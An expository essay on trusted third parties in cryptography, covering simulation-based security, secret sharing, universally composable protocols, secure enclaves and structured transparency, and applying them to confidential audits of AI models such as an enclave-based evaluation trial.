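# The ideal trusted third party in cryptography and the verification of AI without disclosing secrets

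## How an imagined trusted party defines security

In cryptography, a trusted third party is an intermediary that participants in a joint task rely on to keep their inputs secret and compute the agreed result correctly. Notaries, auditors and escrow agents play this role in ordinary life, but cryptographers mostly use the idea as a standard for judging protocols. They imagine an intermediary whom nobody can bribe, hack or coerce, and work out what the participants could learn and do with its help. A protocol that replaces the intermediary is secure if it lets the participants learn and do no more than that. Proposals for checking the AI work of companies and rival states without disclosing their secrets use the same idea.

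Suppose that three AI companies want to publish the total computing power they spent on training models last year, but each regards its own figure as a trade secret. A trusted third party could collect the figures in private, announce the total and forget the rest. Such a party is hard to find. An accounting firm might leak the figures to other clients or through staff who change jobs, and a court can order a regulator to hand over its files. Keeping all three figures in one place also gives thieves a single target. Escudero (2022), in *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation*, describes the same difficulty with pay data. A campaign group wants to compare the average pay of men and women across a city's companies, which accept the comparison but do not want to hand over their records. A study of this kind took place in Boston without anyone collecting the records.

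The Boston study used secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning only the agreed outputs. Three other tools often appear alongside it. A commitment fixes a secret without revealing it, so that when the owner later opens it, others can check that the secret hasn't changed. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. For example, a bank customer could prove that a balance exceeds some threshold without revealing the amount. A secure enclave is an isolated region of a processor, meant to hide its data even from the machine's owner and to issue an attestation, a signed statement that a particular program produced a particular output. Using an enclave requires trusting the chip and its manufacturer, whereas the security of MPC, commitments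 and zero-knowledge proofs rests on mathematics, usually with an assumption that some problem is hard to compute.

### The ideal world and the real one

The definition goes back to *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987), in which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson considered parties who want to run an agreed program on their secret inputs, with a sum as the first example. They wrote that an "extra, trusted party" would solve the problem, but that in real life there may be no such party, and they found it grotesque that a game for *n* people should need *n* + 1 to play it. They gave a general method for the players to simulate the trusted party among themselves.

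The idea of simulating a trusted party remained rather informal. Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, remarked that the early papers gave only an intuitive account of security, and that researchers had never rigorously proved many of the best-known constructions secure. Goldwasser and Levin, Micali and Rogaway, and Beaver each proposed general definitions. Goldreich later wrote out the 1987 construction in full, with his own definition of security. Canetti calls that definition essentially the same as Canetti's when the set of corrupted parties is fixed in advance. The definition that became standard compares two imagined experiments.

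In the ideal world, every party gives its input to an incorruptible trusted party, which runs a precisely specified program called the ideal functionality and returns to each party its own output. The adversary, an algorithm that controls the dishonest parties, can only see their inputs, replace them, and see the outputs they receive.

In the real world there is no trusted party. The participants exchange messages as the protocol prescribes, and the adversary sees everything that the dishonest participants see. A malicious adversary also decides what they send.

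At the end of either experiment, the honest parties output their results and the adversary outputs whatever it likes, up to a full record of what it saw. Canetti treats all these outputs together as a single random quantity, the joint output. Write *f* for the ideal functionality, π for the protocol and *x* for the list of everyone's inputs. Then π is secure if, for every real adversary 𝒜, there is an ideal-world adversary 𝒮 such that, for every *x*,

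IDEAL(*f*, 𝒮, *x*) ≈ REAL(π, 𝒜, *x*).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two joint outputs apart. For every efficient test and every constant *c*, the probability that the test outputs "real" differs between the two cases by less than 1/*n*^c once the security parameter *n* (roughly, the key length) is large enough. Some protocols give a stronger guarantee, that the two distributions are identical.

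The algorithm 𝒮 is called the simulator because security proofs use it to simulate what the adversary sees. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains the idea using encryption. An eavesdropper may already know something about a message, such as that it is in English, so the definition of security compares an eavesdropper who receives the encrypted message with one who receives only its length. It requires that both do about equally well at guessing any fact about the message. The proof constructs the second eavesdropper from the first: it encrypts a string of zeros of the same length, runs the first eavesdropper's algorithm on the result, and copies the answer. If the answers differed noticeably from those on the true message, the algorithm could be used to tell encryptions apart, which a good cipher rules out. The same reasoning applies to joint computation. If a simulator can reproduce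 everything the adversary saw from the permitted information alone, then the adversary's view contained nothing more of use.

Cryptographers define security with an imagined trusted party, rather than a list of requirements, because a list might leave out one that matters in the next application. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, lists five requirements but says that the list is not a definition: privacy, correctness, inputs chosen independently of other people's inputs, guaranteed delivery of the output, and fairness (a cheat gets the result only if the honest parties do). Independence of inputs, for example, is easy to overlook. With some encryption schemes, a bidder who sees a rival's encrypted bid of $100 can turn it into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without learning the number, which defeats the auction even though the rival's bid stays private.

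The requirements are also hard to state one by one because they depend on each other. Canetti gives a small example in which two parties each hold one bit and want the exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The first party sends its bit to the second, and the second announces the result. Secrecy holds trivially, because anyone who knows the result and one bit can work out the other. Correctness also holds, in the sense that the announced result always fits some bit that the second party might have held. Yet the second party can choose the result. It could not do so in the ideal world, where both bits go to the trusted party before anything comes back. I think the field values this definition mainly because nobody has to foresee the attack, since a secure protocol excludes whatever the ideal world excludes.

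The definition also has a practical benefit. Lindell's review points out that an engineer who builds on an MPC protocol need only ask whether the system would be safe with an incorruptible trusted party in place of the protocol. The answer carries over to the real system, within limits. Canetti's 2000 definition covers a protocol that runs while no other protocol is running. Security alongside other protocols requires a stronger definition, universal composability, which Canetti (2001) introduced in *Universally Composable Security*.

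### Adding 4, 7 and 5 without showing them

Let the three companies' figures be 4, 7 and 5, in some large unit of computation. The ideal functionality takes the three numbers and announces their sum, 16. A simple protocol does the same by additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces that add up to it. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that after each addition one keeps only the remainder on division by 101. (The modulus has to exceed any possible total; real figures would need a much larger one.)

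Company A splits its figure, 4, into three shares. It picks two numbers at random between 0 and 100, say 88 and 81, and sends 88 to B and 81 to C. It keeps 37 as the third share, because 37 + 88 + 81 = 206, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101. B and C split their own figures in the same way. Each company then adds up the three shares it holds and publishes the result, called its partial sum.

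| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's figure | 37 | 88 | 81 | 4 |
| Shares of B's figure | 52 | 23 | 33 | 7 |
| Shares of C's figure | 61 | 14 | 31 | 5 |
| Published partial sum | 49 | 24 | 44 | 16 |

The partial sums add up to 117, which leaves 16. The method works because adding the table by columns gives the same total as adding it by rows.

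To determine how much A has learned, we first assume that A is curious but follows the rules. Cryptographers call such an adversary semi-honest or passive. Goldreich and colleagues gave the example of a voter who respects the majority's decision but still wants to find out who voted for whom. In this case the simulator receives A's input, 4, and the output, 16, and has to produce everything A saw: A's own random choices, the shares that arrived from B and C, and the two partial sums that B and C published.

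The simulator picks A's two outgoing shares at random and calculates the share A keeps. It then picks two more random numbers as the incoming shares from B and C, which, together with the share A keeps, determine A's partial sum. It picks B's partial sum at random and chooses C's so that the total is 16 modulo 101. Suppose the simulator draws the same numbers as in the table for A's shares and the incoming ones, so that A's partial sum is 49, and then draws 70 for B's partial sum. It must set C's to 16 − 49 − 70 = −103, which is 99 modulo 101.

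The simulated view has exactly the same distribution as A's view of a real run. In the real protocol, the shares that reach A are uniformly random. B's partial sum also looks random to A, because it includes a share that B kept private. The total and the other two partial sums then determine C's. The simulator never used the numbers 7 and 5, so A's view can depend on them only through their sum. For example, A would have seen the same numbers if B's figure had been 1 and C's 11, with B sending C the share 27 instead of 33 and C keeping 37 instead of 31.

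A learns that B and C together spent 12, but it would also learn that from a trusted third party. Likewise, if A and B pool what they know, they can subtract their combined 11 from the total of 16 to get C's figure. No protocol for computing this total could prevent these inferences, and the definition of security does not require one to.

Suppose C is malicious, meaning that it may depart from the protocol in any way. The usual model also lets a malicious adversary send its messages last in each round, after reading those of the honest parties. A has published 49 and B has published 24. C holds 44, so it already knows the true total, but it wants others to believe that the total is 30. It therefore publishes 58, because 49 + 24 + 58 equals 30 modulo 101, and A and B have no more reason to suspect 58 than 44.

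C has learned nothing it should not know, so privacy is intact, but the protocol still fails the definition. In the ideal world, C must submit its input before it learns anything. To make the total 30, it would have to submit 19, which it could work out only by knowing that A's and B's figures add up to 11. If A and B had drawn their figures at random from 0 to 100, any number C submitted would have a 1 in 101 chance of making the total 30. In the real protocol, C makes the total 30 every time. The two worlds can therefore be distinguished by checking whether the honest companies ended up with 30, so no simulator exists for this adversary.

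An obvious repair is for every company to publish a commitment to its partial sum, and for the companies to open the commitments only after all three are published. Lindell's tutorial analyses the same device in Blum's protocol for tossing a coin between two parties who distrust each other. C can still commit to a false partial sum, but it must do so without seeing the other companies' partial sums. If it adds 14 to the true value, the total rises by 14, just as it would if C had overstated its input to a trusted party by 14.

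Two gaps remain. The first is that C can wait for A and B to open their commitments, work out the total, and then refuse to open its own, so that A and B never learn the total. Many definitions permit this by letting the adversary in the ideal world receive its output first and then tell the trusted party to stop. Cryptographers call this security with abort. The second gap is the same problem as the $101 bid. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* describes a well-known commitment scheme in which an attacker can turn someone else's commitment to *x* into a commitment to *x* + 1 without knowing *x*, and can open it once the other party has opened theirs. If the protocol used the same modulus as that scheme, C could combine the commitments of A and B into a commitment to 30 minus both their partial sums, making the original attack possible again. In Goldreich and colleagues'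 more elaborate general remedy, each party first fixes its input and random choices, then attaches to every message a zero-knowledge proof that an honest party in its position would have sent the same message. A cheating party can then do little except follow the protocol or stop.

How much of this protection is worthwhile depends on who the parties are. Security against parties that follow the rules is a weak guarantee, but it rules out accidental leaks, which may be enough for partners who mostly trust each other, though not for rivals. Lindell also describes an intermediate model, covert security, in which a party that cheats may succeed but has a known probability of being caught. This model suits cases where being caught carries a real penalty.

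### What a perfect intermediary would still allow

Even a flawless protocol is no more secure than the trusted party it imitates, and a trusted party cannot solve some serious problems.

Participants can lie to the trusted party. If B submits 1 instead of 7, the trusted party announces a total of 10, and only B knows enough to correct it to 16. In Lindell's example, two people want to know which of them earns more, and either can enter the largest possible salary while following the protocol exactly. Goldreich and colleagues asked of private inputs in 1987, "What stops someone from pretending", and answered by defining each party's input as whatever it had locked in at the start. This prevents a party from changing its input partway through, but doesn't ensure that the input is true. The protocol can require signed inputs and check the signatures inside the computation, which slows it somewhat,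 but then somebody has to measure each company's computing and sign for it, and the participants have to trust whoever does. For the three companies, this seems to me the weakest point of the whole scheme, because an honest measurement is harder to get than the sum.

The output may also reveal what the computation protected. If only A and B had taken part, A could have subtracted its own figure from the total of 11 to learn that B's was 7. If the membership changes and both totals are published, 16 for all three companies and 11 for A and B, anyone can subtract to find C's figure. A series of questions that look harmless can reveal just as much. Suppose that C's figure is a whole number from 0 to 1,023 and that a trusted party will say only whether it reaches a threshold that the questioner names. The questioner asks about 512, then about 256 or 768 depending on the answer, and so on. Each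 answer halves the range, and because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten answers leave a single number, even though each computation was perfectly secure. As Lindell puts it, MPC protects the process and not the output. Protecting the output requires other techniques, such as a cap on the number of questions, or differential privacy, which adds a little random noise so that the results don't reveal any individual entry. Escudero notes that the noise makes the results approximate and that more privacy means less precision.

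Someone must also choose which function to compute. In Goldreich and colleagues' framework, a protocol that reveals everyone's inputs meets the privacy requirement if those inputs are the agreed output, because it reveals nothing beyond that output. Our three companies might publish their total, the size of the largest single training run, or only whether anyone had passed some limit. Each choice would give the public different information and expose a different company. A trusted party could compute any of them, and cryptography offers no way to choose between them. Structured transparency, a later framework for information sharing, starts with the choice of who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it.

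## When a protocol or a device can replace the trusted party

A protocol can match its imagined trusted party perfectly when it runs alone and still fail when it runs alongside something else. Suppose the bidders in a sealed-bid auction each publish a commitment to a bid, then open their commitments once bidding has closed. Pedersen's 1991 commitment scheme passes the usual tests of security, but it would let a rival win this auction by one unit. It is the same scheme from Canetti's tutorial that would let company C alter another company's commitment.

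The scheme uses a public prime modulus and two public numbers, *g* and *h*. To commit to a bid *x*, a bidder picks a random number *r* and publishes *g*ˣ × *h*ʳ, reduced modulo the prime. To open the commitment, the bidder reveals *x* and *r*, and everyone repeats the calculation. Real systems use enormous numbers, but this example uses a modulus of 23, *g* = 2, *h* = 3, and bids and random numbers from 0 to 10. To bid 4 with *r* = 2, a bidder calculates 2⁴ × 3² = 144 and publishes 6, the remainder after dividing by 23.

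The 6 reveals nothing about the bid, because every possible bid produces 6 with exactly one value of *r*. For example, a bid of 7 produces it with *r* = 3. To switch from 4 to 7 later, the bidder would have to find the value of *r* that goes with 7, which amounts to finding the power of *h* that equals *g*. This is easy modulo 23 but infeasible for ordinary computers when the numbers are large.

A rival who knows neither the bid nor the random number behind it now multiplies the published 6 by *g* and submits 12. When the first bidder opens with 4 and 2, the rival opens with 5 and 2, and the check succeeds because 2⁵ × 3² = 288, which leaves a remainder of 12. Both of the scheme's guarantees held, since the first bid stayed secret until its owner opened it and the rival had no choice about how to open 12. But the scheme doesn't guarantee that two people's commitments are independent, and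 nobody would notice this gap by studying one commitment at a time.

Cryptographers have built commitments that resist this trick, but the standard guarantee covers only other commitments made with the same scheme. Canetti describes a rival who announces a different scheme, where committing to *x* means using the first scheme to commit to *x* − 1. The rival copies the first bidder's commitment unchanged, and when that commitment is opened as 4, the rival's copy counts as a bid of 5. The rival could even do this in another auction, among people who have never heard of the first one.

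A protocol that is safe to run once can leak its secret when two copies run at the same time. In another of Canetti's examples, a prover gives a zero-knowledge proof and then sets the verifier a puzzle that the verifier cannot solve alone. If the verifier answers correctly, the prover reveals the secret; otherwise, the prover solves a puzzle of the verifier's choosing. This added exchange is harmless in a single run. In two simultaneous runs, the verifier can submit the puzzle from the second run as its chosen puzzle in the first, then use the prover's solution to answer the second and obtain the secret.

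### Security in any surroundings

The stand-alone definition misses such attacks because it compares the real and ideal worlds only by their final outputs. Universal composability (UC) adds an algorithm called the environment, which represents everything outside the protocol, including users, other protocols and the attacks on them. Canetti points out that the older definition can also include an environment, but that environment only supplies inputs at the start and collects outputs at the end. The UC environment can exchange information with the adversary after every message. At the end it outputs one bit, its guess about which world it is in.

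A protocol π UC-realises an ideal functionality *F* if, for every efficient adversary 𝒜, there is an efficient simulator 𝒮 such that, for every efficient environment 𝒵, the difference

| Pr[𝒵 outputs 1 with π and 𝒜] − Pr[𝒵 outputs 1 with *F* and 𝒮] |

is negligible, by the standard already used for the stand-alone definition.

This stricter test yields the composition theorem. Let ρ be a larger protocol, such as an auction, that uses an ideal functionality *F* any number of times. If π UC-realises *F*, then replacing every use of *F* with a run of π produces a protocol that no efficient environment can distinguish from the original. The proof makes the replacements one at a time. An environment that could distinguish the fully ideal system from the fully real one would have to distinguish the systems before and after at least one replacement, and so would break a single copy of π. The errors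 add up, so if each of a thousand copies can be distinguished from the ideal with an advantage of at most 2⁻⁶⁰, the whole system can be distinguished from the ideal with an advantage of at most about 2⁻⁵⁰.

The theorem lets one team prove that an auction is secure when it uses ideal commitments, while another team proves a commitment protocol secure without needing to know about the auction. The surrounding protocols need not exist yet. One condition is that π shares no internal state, such as a key or a random string, with other protocols. Extensions of the theorem cover shared state but have stricter requirements for the protocol.

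The simulator, however, loses its most useful technique, rewinding, on which traditional proofs often rely. To rewind, the simulator saves the state of the adversary's algorithm, sends it a message, and restores the saved state if the reply is unhelpful. Suppose that, to toss a coin, one party commits to a random bit, the other replies with its own bit, and the result is the exclusive-or of the two. The simulator must make the result match a coin that the trusted party has already tossed. It can commit to a random bit, look at the reply, and rewind if the result is wrong, which takes two attempts on average. In the UC setting, the reply may come from the environment, which has already seen the first commitment. The simulator cannot rewind the environment, because the environment represents the rest of the network, which a real attacker could not reset either.

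According to Canetti's tutorial, any definition that preserves basic security when a protocol runs alongside arbitrary other protocols already implies UC security, so relaxing the definition would mean losing the composition theorem.

### Who has to be honest, and what they must trust beforehand

When most participants are honest, protocols can UC-realise practically any functionality, under conditions given in *Treading the Impossible* (Canetti, 2007). The 1988 protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, with its messages suitably encrypted, works if fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt, every message reliably identifies its sender, and the network is synchronous, meaning messages arrive in predictable rounds. A technique by Rabin and Ben-Or extends this to any corrupt minority. The three companies that wanted to add up their computing power would need this extension to tolerate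 one cheat, because one in three is not fewer than a third. Other techniques handle networks where messages arrive at unpredictable times.

Parties who lack an honest majority can recruit helper servers that contribute no inputs and receive no outputs. The arrangement works as long as most of the servers stay honest. The parties then trust a committee instead of one intermediary, and a thief or a court would need to get data from several of the servers to learn anything.

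Two parties on their own are much worse off, since either may cheat. In *Universally Composable Commitments*, Canetti and Fischlin (2001) proved that two parties cannot UC-realise an ideal commitment without a set-up assumption, something they must trust before the protocol starts. The ideal commitment functionality works like a sealed envelope. It stores the committer's value, notifies the receiver that a value exists, and releases the value when the committer requests it.

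The proof starts by assuming that a secure protocol exists. An environment picks a secret random bit and has a corrupt committer commit to it by following the protocol honestly. In the ideal world, the simulator must put the correct bit into the envelope before the environment asks to open it, or the environment will notice the error when the envelope opens. So the simulator can work out the committed bit from the messages alone, without rewinding. But then a dishonest receiver can run the same algorithm on an honest committer's messages and learn the bit early. With a real envelope, the receiver could only guess and would be right half the time. The protocol therefore fails to hide the bit, which contradicts the assumption that it was secure.

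Similar arguments rule out UC-secure coin tossing and zero-knowledge proofs between two parties with no set-up. In *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-Up Assumptions*, Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell (2006) determined exactly which functions in several classes of deterministic functions two parties can compute under these conditions. The general method of Goldreich and colleagues from 1987 still works for two parties whose protocol runs alone, but without set-up they cannot keep its guarantee when arbitrary other protocols run alongside.

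One remedy is a common random string, a public string that all parties trust to be random, or more generally a reference string drawn from some other agreed distribution. Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002) proved in *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* that parties with such a string can UC-realise any functionality, however many of them are corrupt.

A public string helps because the simulator generates it in the ideal world and can plant a trapdoor, a secret that lets it do what nobody else can. In the toy auction, the trapdoor is 7, because 3⁷ = 2,187 leaves a remainder of 2 modulo 23. Anyone who knows the trapdoor can publish 6 and open it as a bid of 4, 7 or anything else by adjusting *r*. A UC simulator needs this power when it imitates an honest committer whose value it does not yet know. It must also be able to read a dishonest committer's value,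 as in the impossibility proof.

Canetti and Fischlin's construction provides both powers. Their string contains a public encryption key and two functions, *f*₀ and *f*₁. Without the trapdoor, nobody can feasibly find an input to each function that gives the same output. To commit to a bit *b*, the committer picks a random *x*, publishes *f_b*(*x*), and attaches two ciphertexts. The one in position *b* encrypts *x* and the other encrypts only zeros. To open the commitment, the committer reveals *b*, *x* and the randomness used to encrypt *x*. A simulator that made the string can decrypt the ciphertexts to find the bit. It can also use the trapdoor to find matching inputs for the two functions, encrypt both, and later open the commitment as either bit. Each ciphertext also includes the committer's identity, which prevents a rival from copying the commitment as its own.

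Whoever makes the string in practice could keep the same secrets. *Treading the Impossible* acknowledges that a subverted source of the string can undermine security completely without anyone detecting it. Relying on the string's maker is still an improvement on relying on a trusted third party, which sees every input to every computation. The maker never handles anyone's data and can destroy its equipment before the first protocol begins. But two rivals cannot produce the string themselves by tossing coins, because they cannot perform UC-secure coin tossing without already having one.

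Several alternatives spread the trust or change its object:

- In a key registry, parties register public keys and show that they know the matching secret keys. Each party has to trust its own registry with its secret, but other registries only to check that keys are properly formed. This is still more than an ordinary directory of public keys requires, since a directory needs no evidence about secret keys.
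- Parties could derive a string from astronomical measurements or stock-market fluctuations. Existing proofs for a standard reference string break down if its distribution is even slightly wrong. Special protocols tolerate an imperfect source, but only if it is unpredictable enough and an efficient algorithm with a short description could have generated it.
- If the parties know limits on how long messages take and how far their clocks drift apart, they can generate a string themselves. The limits have to hold only while they do so.

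If every protocol shares the same set-up, such as a single string, and that set-up only publishes information, two parties again cannot UC-realise commitment. One symptom is a loss of deniability. A protocol that uses a globally shared string can leave a participant with evidence to show an outsider that the other person took part, whereas dealing through a real trusted party leaves none.

### The right to walk away

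Fairness means that either both parties get the output or neither does. It fails for a simpler reason, which is that whoever learns the result first can stop, as with company C's refusal to open its commitment. Suppose Alice learns the result of a coin toss before Bob and wants it to be 1. If it is 0, she disconnects, and Bob has to toss a coin alone. This raises the probability that Bob ends up with 1 from one-half to three-quarters.

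Adding rounds reduces the bias without removing it. Cleve showed in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that a two-party protocol with *r* rounds always lets a cheat bias the coin by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r*. Chung, Guo and colleagues note in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that the difficulty extends to larger groups with a corrupt majority, even if the corrupt parties only stop early. Two parties can compute some functions fairly, but no method works for all functions in the standard setting. A trusted third party could ensure fairness for any function by sending both parties their outputs.

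### A processor in place of the intermediary

A secure enclave seems to avoid these problems, because it is a physical device that accepts secret inputs, runs an agreed program and signs the result. In *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017) studied what enclaves could achieve if they worked exactly as intended, and modelled all such processors as one ideal functionality. Anyone who owns a processor can install a program and run it repeatedly. The functionality keeps the program's memory private between runs and returns each output with an attestation. All attestations are signed with the same manufacturer's key, so they prove that a genuine processor ran the program but don't identify which one.

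This idealised enclave can do things that software alone cannot. A hospital could send an encrypted database to a cloud company's enclave, together with a program that adds noise to its answers to statistical queries and stops answering once it has used up a fixed privacy budget. The enclave keeps a record of how much of the budget remains. With ordinary software, the cloud company could copy the program before the first query and restart the copy whenever the budget ran out. Pass and colleagues proved that even perfect obfuscation, which would hide everything about a program except its outputs, could not prevent this.

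A single such processor cannot serve as an all-purpose trusted party. Pass and colleagues proved that if one of two parties lacks a processor, UC-secure computation of general functions is impossible without further set-up, however good the other party's processor is. They call the intuition that one processor is enough "technically imprecise and dangerous to presume", though they initially expected something similar themselves.

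The shared manufacturer's key causes the problem. If only Alice has a processor, Bob can show outsiders an attestation from it as proof that some processor owner took part, since he could not have produced it himself. If Bob has a processor too, the attestation proves nothing, because he might have made it. The proof about sealed envelopes also applies again. When a corrupt committer has no processor, the simulator sees only the committer's messages, and anything it can extract from them, a receiver could also extract from an honest committer's messages. A committer with a processor has to enter the value into it, where the simulator can observe the value but the real receiver cannot.

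When both parties have processors, the protocol is short. The two enclaves agree on an encryption key, exchange the parties' inputs in encrypted form, and each compute the output for their owner. The amount of cryptography doesn't grow with the length of the program. However, the program needs an unusual extra entry point that lets each party dictate the output of its own enclave. Honest parties don't use it, but the simulator in the security proof needs it to make the output match the ideal functionality. Pass and colleagues use the example to warn engineers that the most natural design may have no proof of security. Some proposals for checking AI compute between rivals are designed to avoid requiring processors on both sides.

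If only a cloud server has a processor, an additional reference string and an authority that can issue secret keys tied to people's identities are enough for its clients. Honest clients never request these keys, but the security proof depends on corrupt clients being able to. Pass and colleagues suggest that the authority could be a trusted third party, perhaps the chip's manufacturer. This arrangement still involves an intermediary, but one with a smaller role and no access to the data.

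Processors do not guarantee fairness unless they contain trusted clocks. If both parties have such clocks, their enclaves can compute the output, withhold it, and schedule its release for a very distant time. The enclaves then take turns sending acknowledgements, each of which halves the recipient's waiting time. For example, if the wait starts at 1,024 rounds and a cheating party stops responding when its own wait has fallen to 64, the honest party waits at most 128. A real protocol would start with a far longer wait. In general, if one party learns the output by round *r*, the other learns it by round 2*r*.

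A clock on only one side is not enough for general fairness, even with the additional reference string, because the party without a processor can run its own software ahead to the end without waiting. A single clock is enough for a fair coin toss. The enclave sends the result to the other party over an encrypted channel one round before showing it to the enclave's owner, so the owner must decide whether to interfere before seeing it.

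All of these theorems assume a processor that meets the specification, and Pass and colleagues explicitly do not claim that any existing processor does. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in commercial enclaves, including ways to infer secrets from timing or power consumption. Martinico and Kohlweiss (2024), in *AGATE*, doubt that any real design can meet the idealised standard, or that manufacturers will converge on a single design. They propose describing an enclave by the features its programs can use, the attacks an adversary can carry out, and the information its attestations contain. Designers would then have to state the minimum features their protocol needs and the worst attacks it can tolerate.

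The hospital's privacy budget shows why the list of attacks matters. In a rollback attack, the machine's owner restores an enclave to an earlier saved state. The cloud company could restore the full budget after each query and keep asking, even if every query ran correctly and carried a valid attestation. Martinico and Kohlweiss give a template for building a stronger enclave from a weaker one by wrapping programs in additional code, and rollback is their example of an attack this can remove. The attestation must then cover the wrapper as well as the program, since a verifier who checks only the program cannot tell whether the protection is there.

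Other failures leave more of an enclave's guarantees intact. Pass and colleagues also analyse a "transparent" enclave, which leaks everything a program does but keeps the manufacturer's signing key secret. It cannot hide a hospital's records, but two parties who each have one can still make UC-secure commitments. Martinico and Kohlweiss also discuss a model in which the manufacturer has built in a way to make any chip record its owner's data. The chip would still run the agreed program correctly, so its attestation would still be valid and the owner would have no warning.

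## Structured transparency and the auditing of AI companies

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether an AI company's unreleased model gives useful help with biological weapons. The institute has written 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which it can't publish because they touch on dangerous knowledge and because the company could train the model on them. The company won't hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy could run the model. In principle, cryptography can compute the model's score while keeping both the questions and the weights secret. The two sides still have to agree on who learns the score, whether the company may ask for a second run, and how the institute can tell that it tested the right model.

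Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) offered a vocabulary for such decisions in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They call the goal structured transparency, which means allowing productive uses of information without also allowing its misuse. The essay *Security without Dystopia* applies the idea to states that want to reveal particular facts and keep the rest secret.

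The 2020 paper names three obstacles. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can reuse it or pass it on, and the sender can't stop them. If the company gives the institute its weights, it has to trust the institute's staff and computers from then on. The bundling problem arises when a fact is convincing only alongside other facts. A driving licence proves that a customer is old enough to drink, but it also shows the barman an address, and a date of birth cut out of the licence would prove nothing. The usual answer to both problems is an overseer who sees everything and reports only what matters. This creates the recursive oversight problem, which is that somebody then has to watch the overseer, who knows more than anyone else.

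The 2020 abstract describes all three obstacles as less fundamental than they often appear, but the 2024 version, *Structured transparency*, treats copying as the central problem and acknowledges that nobody can solve it. It adds that *n* parties who share data with one another have *n*(*n* − 1) relationships to settle, so three companies have 6 and ten have 90. It describes bundling and recursive oversight (now "recursive enforcement") as problems that make copying worse and that existing techniques can partly solve. It also introduces the edit problem, which is that a recipient can't tell whether the sender altered the information first. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) had already listed this problem, with the example of a model that somebody modifies after its audit. The later version of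 *Structured transparency* is more accurate about copying, because cryptography can spare a company from sending its weights but can't recall a copy already sent.

### Five components and the ideal functionality

Both versions divide structured transparency into the same five components. The table applies them to the biology audit.

| Component | Meaning | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without being able to read it | The institute never sees the weights, and the company never sees the questions |
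| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the inputs | The score gives away neither the questions nor the weights |
| Input verification | The inputs come from the right source and have the properties claimed for them | The model under test is the one the company will release |
| Output verification | The recipient can check how the result came about | The score comes from the agreed test code, run in full |
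| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee about the rules and about who can change them | Neither side can alter the test, repeat it or publish the score alone |

An ideal functionality supplies only some of these components. Neither version of the paper defines security by comparison with a simulator, so the following mapping is an interpretation of the framework. The functionality takes the weights *w* from the company and the questions *q* from the institute, and returns *f*(*w*, *q*), the number of correct answers, to both. This gives input privacy, since each side receives only the score. It also assures both sides that the score is computed correctly, which is most of output verification. The public, which takes no part, would still need a proof or an attestation to check the score.

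Output privacy depends on the choice of *f*. Suppose that each question has four options, the questions always come in the same order, and the company may repeat the test without limit. It submits a program that answers A to everything, then changes its answer to question 1 to B. If the score rises, the answer is B, and if it falls, the answer is A. If the score stays the same, one more run with C shows whether the answer is C or D. At most 2,001 runs give the company the whole answer key, which lets it fake any score, even though the functionality worked correctly every time. The institute could also cheat by proposing test code that outputs the weights as the score. Limiting repeat runs would prevent the company's attack, and carefully reviewing the code might prevent the institute's.

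Input verification needs outside evidence, such as a signature or a public registry of models, to show that the submitted model is the one customers will use. Otherwise the company could submit a version with the dangerous knowledge removed. The definition of security takes *f* as given, so it does not settle questions of flow governance, such as who may write, approve or later replace *f*.

These gaps bear on the framework's most ambitious claim, that cryptography can remove the trusted third party from both services and oversight. For example, a bank could score loan applicants without collecting their records, and a small watchdog could audit information that it isn't allowed to see. If the participants can meet the conditions for MPC, cryptography can remove the need for a third party to see the data. But a human auditor also checks where the records came from and decides which questions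 to ask, and somebody the parties trust still has to do both.

The paper's caveats support this point with the example of a malevolent actor who trains an algorithm on people's encrypted online activity, adds differential privacy so that the results expose no individual, and then uses the results to manipulate everyone. Those people would have excellent input and output privacy, and information would flow exactly where the designer intended.

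### From the framework to a working audit

Bluemke and colleagues applied the five components to AI governance in 2023. Outside researchers could test a model without receiving its weights. Users could check that a deployed model was the one that had passed an audit. The maker of a therapy chatbot could monitor its quality without reading anyone's conversations, and several parties could share control over a sensitive model. Bluemke and colleagues argued that these uses need much of the same software, so governments and companies should design them as one system before separate standards become established. At the time, Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand jointly planned to use PySyft, a software library for privacy-preserving analysis, to let civil society researchers audit the two companies' recommendation algorithms.

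OpenMined, the organisation behind PySyft, later worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, to try an audit much like the biology example. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither partner risked a real secret, because Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public language model, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of its confidential tests.

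Anthropic kept its model on its own server, the institute kept its questions on another, and each offered a mock version in the same format. A researcher at either organisation could write test code using the mocks, then submit it with rules on how the code could use the real assets and who would receive the output. Both sides reviewed and signed the code. They could also check the attestation of a secure enclave on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, in Microsoft's cloud. The two servers then sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted channels, and only the researcher who had started the test received the result. The arrangement was meant to hide the weights from the institute, the questions from Anthropic, and both from the cloud provider. It did not hide the model's architecture, which the outside researcher could see in full.

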